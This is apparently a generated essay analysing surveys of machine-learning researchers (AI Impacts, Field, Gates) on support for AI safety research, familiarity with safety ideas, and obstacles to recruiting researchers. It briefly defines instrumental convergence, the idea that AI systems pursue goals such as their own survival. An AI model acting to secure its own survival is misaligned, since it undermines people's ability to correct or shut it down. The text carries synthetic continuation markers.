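| 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |

Each respondent answered only some of the questions, so the 70% is based on 1,329 people. AI Impacts reports that between 2016 and 2022, the share who wanted "more" priority stayed at 35%, while the share who wanted "much more" rose from 14% to 33%. Most of the increase seems to have come from people who had been content with the existing level.

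The third survey added four venues, but respondents from NeurIPS and ICML had very similar opinions to the rest. Some respondents also saw a new example of safety research, on measuring and reducing bias in AI models. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions, although the new example might have attracted people who cared about fairness and not about extinction.

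Respondents may have been somewhat more favourable to safety than non-respondents. In 2016 they had fewer citations and less time in the field, averaging 8.6 years against 11.1 for a sample of non-respondents. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that less experienced researchers were more sympathetic to safety in the 2022 data. This bias is probably too small to explain a majority of 70%.

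The definition of safety research was also very broad, covering any AI-related research aimed mainly at reducing risks, including policy research and work on making models easier to interpret. And the question was about what society should do, so someone could want more safety research without wanting to do it themselves.

AI Impacts came closer to asking about researchers' own choices when its survey described Stuart Russell's argument that a machine may do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want, and asked how valuable the problem was to work on. In 2022, 58% of respondents called the problem very important or one of the most important in the field, but only 27% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, up from about 8% in 2016. Another 33% thought it equally valuable, so most considered it at least as valuable as other problems. In 2023, Grace and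 colleagues again found that researchers thought the problem important and hard, but generally not more valuable to work on than others.

A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* suggested one explanation by quoting the view that a problem is important only if "you have a reasonable attack" on it. If so, the researchers saw a serious problem but no good way to start, and a publishable version might have helped. However, some may have thought the work premature or believed others were better placed to do it. The survey answers don't show which of these reasons applied.

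### Familiarity with safety problems

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked researchers whether they had heard of the main ideas in AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 replied. About 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, most of whom came through a safety fellowship that Field also belonged to, so the academics' answers are more useful here than the totals.

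More than eight years after "Concrete Problems" came out, 63% of the academics had at most heard of scalable oversight, one of its five problems. 70% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Only 30% were as unfamiliar with the alignment problem in general. Jargon may explain part of this, since 44% of the academics had also at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard tool in machine learning. A vision researcher might also know the problem of supervising a system too complex to check without knowing what safety researchers call it. But many academics had evidently never come across the problem, so it couldn't have recruited them.

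Field found that the respondents least concerned about AI were also the least familiar with these ideas, and suggested teaching them the ideas first. But causation could easily run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The sample also included safety researchers, which strengthens the correlation because they tend to be both worried about AI and familiar with the ideas.

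About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% thought people generally overstated those risks, so at least 20% held both views. Many researchers seem to think that their job calls for reasonable concern, but that the danger isn't great enough to change what they work on.

AI Impacts has also run a newer survey, in 2024. Grace, in *FAQ*, said the results were coming soon.

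### The gap between approval and research

Nobody seems to have asked a large group of researchers both whether they want more safety research and whether they do any. The best comparison within one group comes from Gates's interviews, in which 55 of the 97 participants accepted the alignment argument and three were known to work on alignment. Gates did not ask every participant whether they worked on it, so others might have, but most of those not asked had shown little interest in it.

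A rough calculation for the whole field gives a similar result. The three main conferences accepted 48 safety papers in 2022. If each had five authors and nobody wrote more than one, 240 people wrote them. AI Impacts collected about 21,800 names from the six venues it covered that year, so the 240 would be about 1% of them. This estimate leaves out safety papers at the other three venues, and the conference count used a much narrower definition of safety than the survey did. But even ten times as many authors would be only 11%, compared with the roughly 70% of survey respondents who wanted more safety research.

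Approval was already 69% in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, and was almost the same in October 2023. The jump in safety papers came the following year, so a large rise in approval doesn't seem to be why researchers started working on safety. More likely, people who already approved found a practical reason to do the work. Approval may have risen again since 2023, but it could not have risen eightfold, as safety's share of papers did between 2022 and 2026.

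### Obstacles

A publishable problem would help more with the obstacles that interested researchers named than with the reasons others weren't interested.

| Obstacle | Who mentioned it | Would a publishable problem remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| No specific question to work on | Gates's interested participants | Yes, if it is close to their field |
| No sign of the problem in current systems | Some of Gates's participants who said no | Yes, if they can test it on current systems |
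| The wrong skills or research interests | Gates's participants who said no | Sometimes |
| Too speculative or philosophical | Readers of the introductory texts | Mostly |
| Advanced AI is too far away to worry about | 42% of Field's respondents | No, but they might work on the problem anyway |
| No job, internship or fellowship | People in industry | No |
| No willing adviser | Students who wanted to work on alignment | Partly, since advisers also need papers |

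The evidence on jobs comes from a survey that AI Safety Support, an organisation that helps people enter the field, ran in early 2021. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* compares what 31 academics and 89 people in industry said would help them. The academics were much more interested in reading lists, overviews and project ideas, while those in industry wanted jobs, internships and fellowships. This makes sense, since an engineer at a bank, unlike an academic, usually has to change employer to start on a new problem. But many of these people were not really outsiders, as the survey's organiser guessed that about half had come from the audience of Rob Miles's safety videos.

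Distrust of the safety community is harder to measure. The readers' wish to hear from AI researchers suggests that it matters who presents a problem. One commenter on the reading test complained that effective altruists gave outside researchers too little intellectual credit. A paper at a mainstream conference can avoid some of this distrust because readers can judge it without joining the safety community. Marius Hobbhahn, who had discussed safety with more than 100 academics while a PhD student, found that papers that the academic community had already accepted were good ones to send them. He advised explaining the subject instead of trying to convert people.

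Researchers who doubt the risk are the most interesting case for the recruiting claim, because a good problem might still draw them in. But Gates mostly asked about alignment work after an argument about danger, and usually didn't ask researchers who rejected the argument, let alone offer them a problem from their own subfield. Their lack of interest is therefore weak evidence about whether such a problem could have attracted them.

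Some people lacked only information. The organiser of the AI Safety Support survey estimated, very roughly and from memory, that 20% to 70% of respondents had asked for help that already existed but that they didn't know about. This fits Field's finding that many researchers had barely heard of problems that safety researchers had been publishing on for years.
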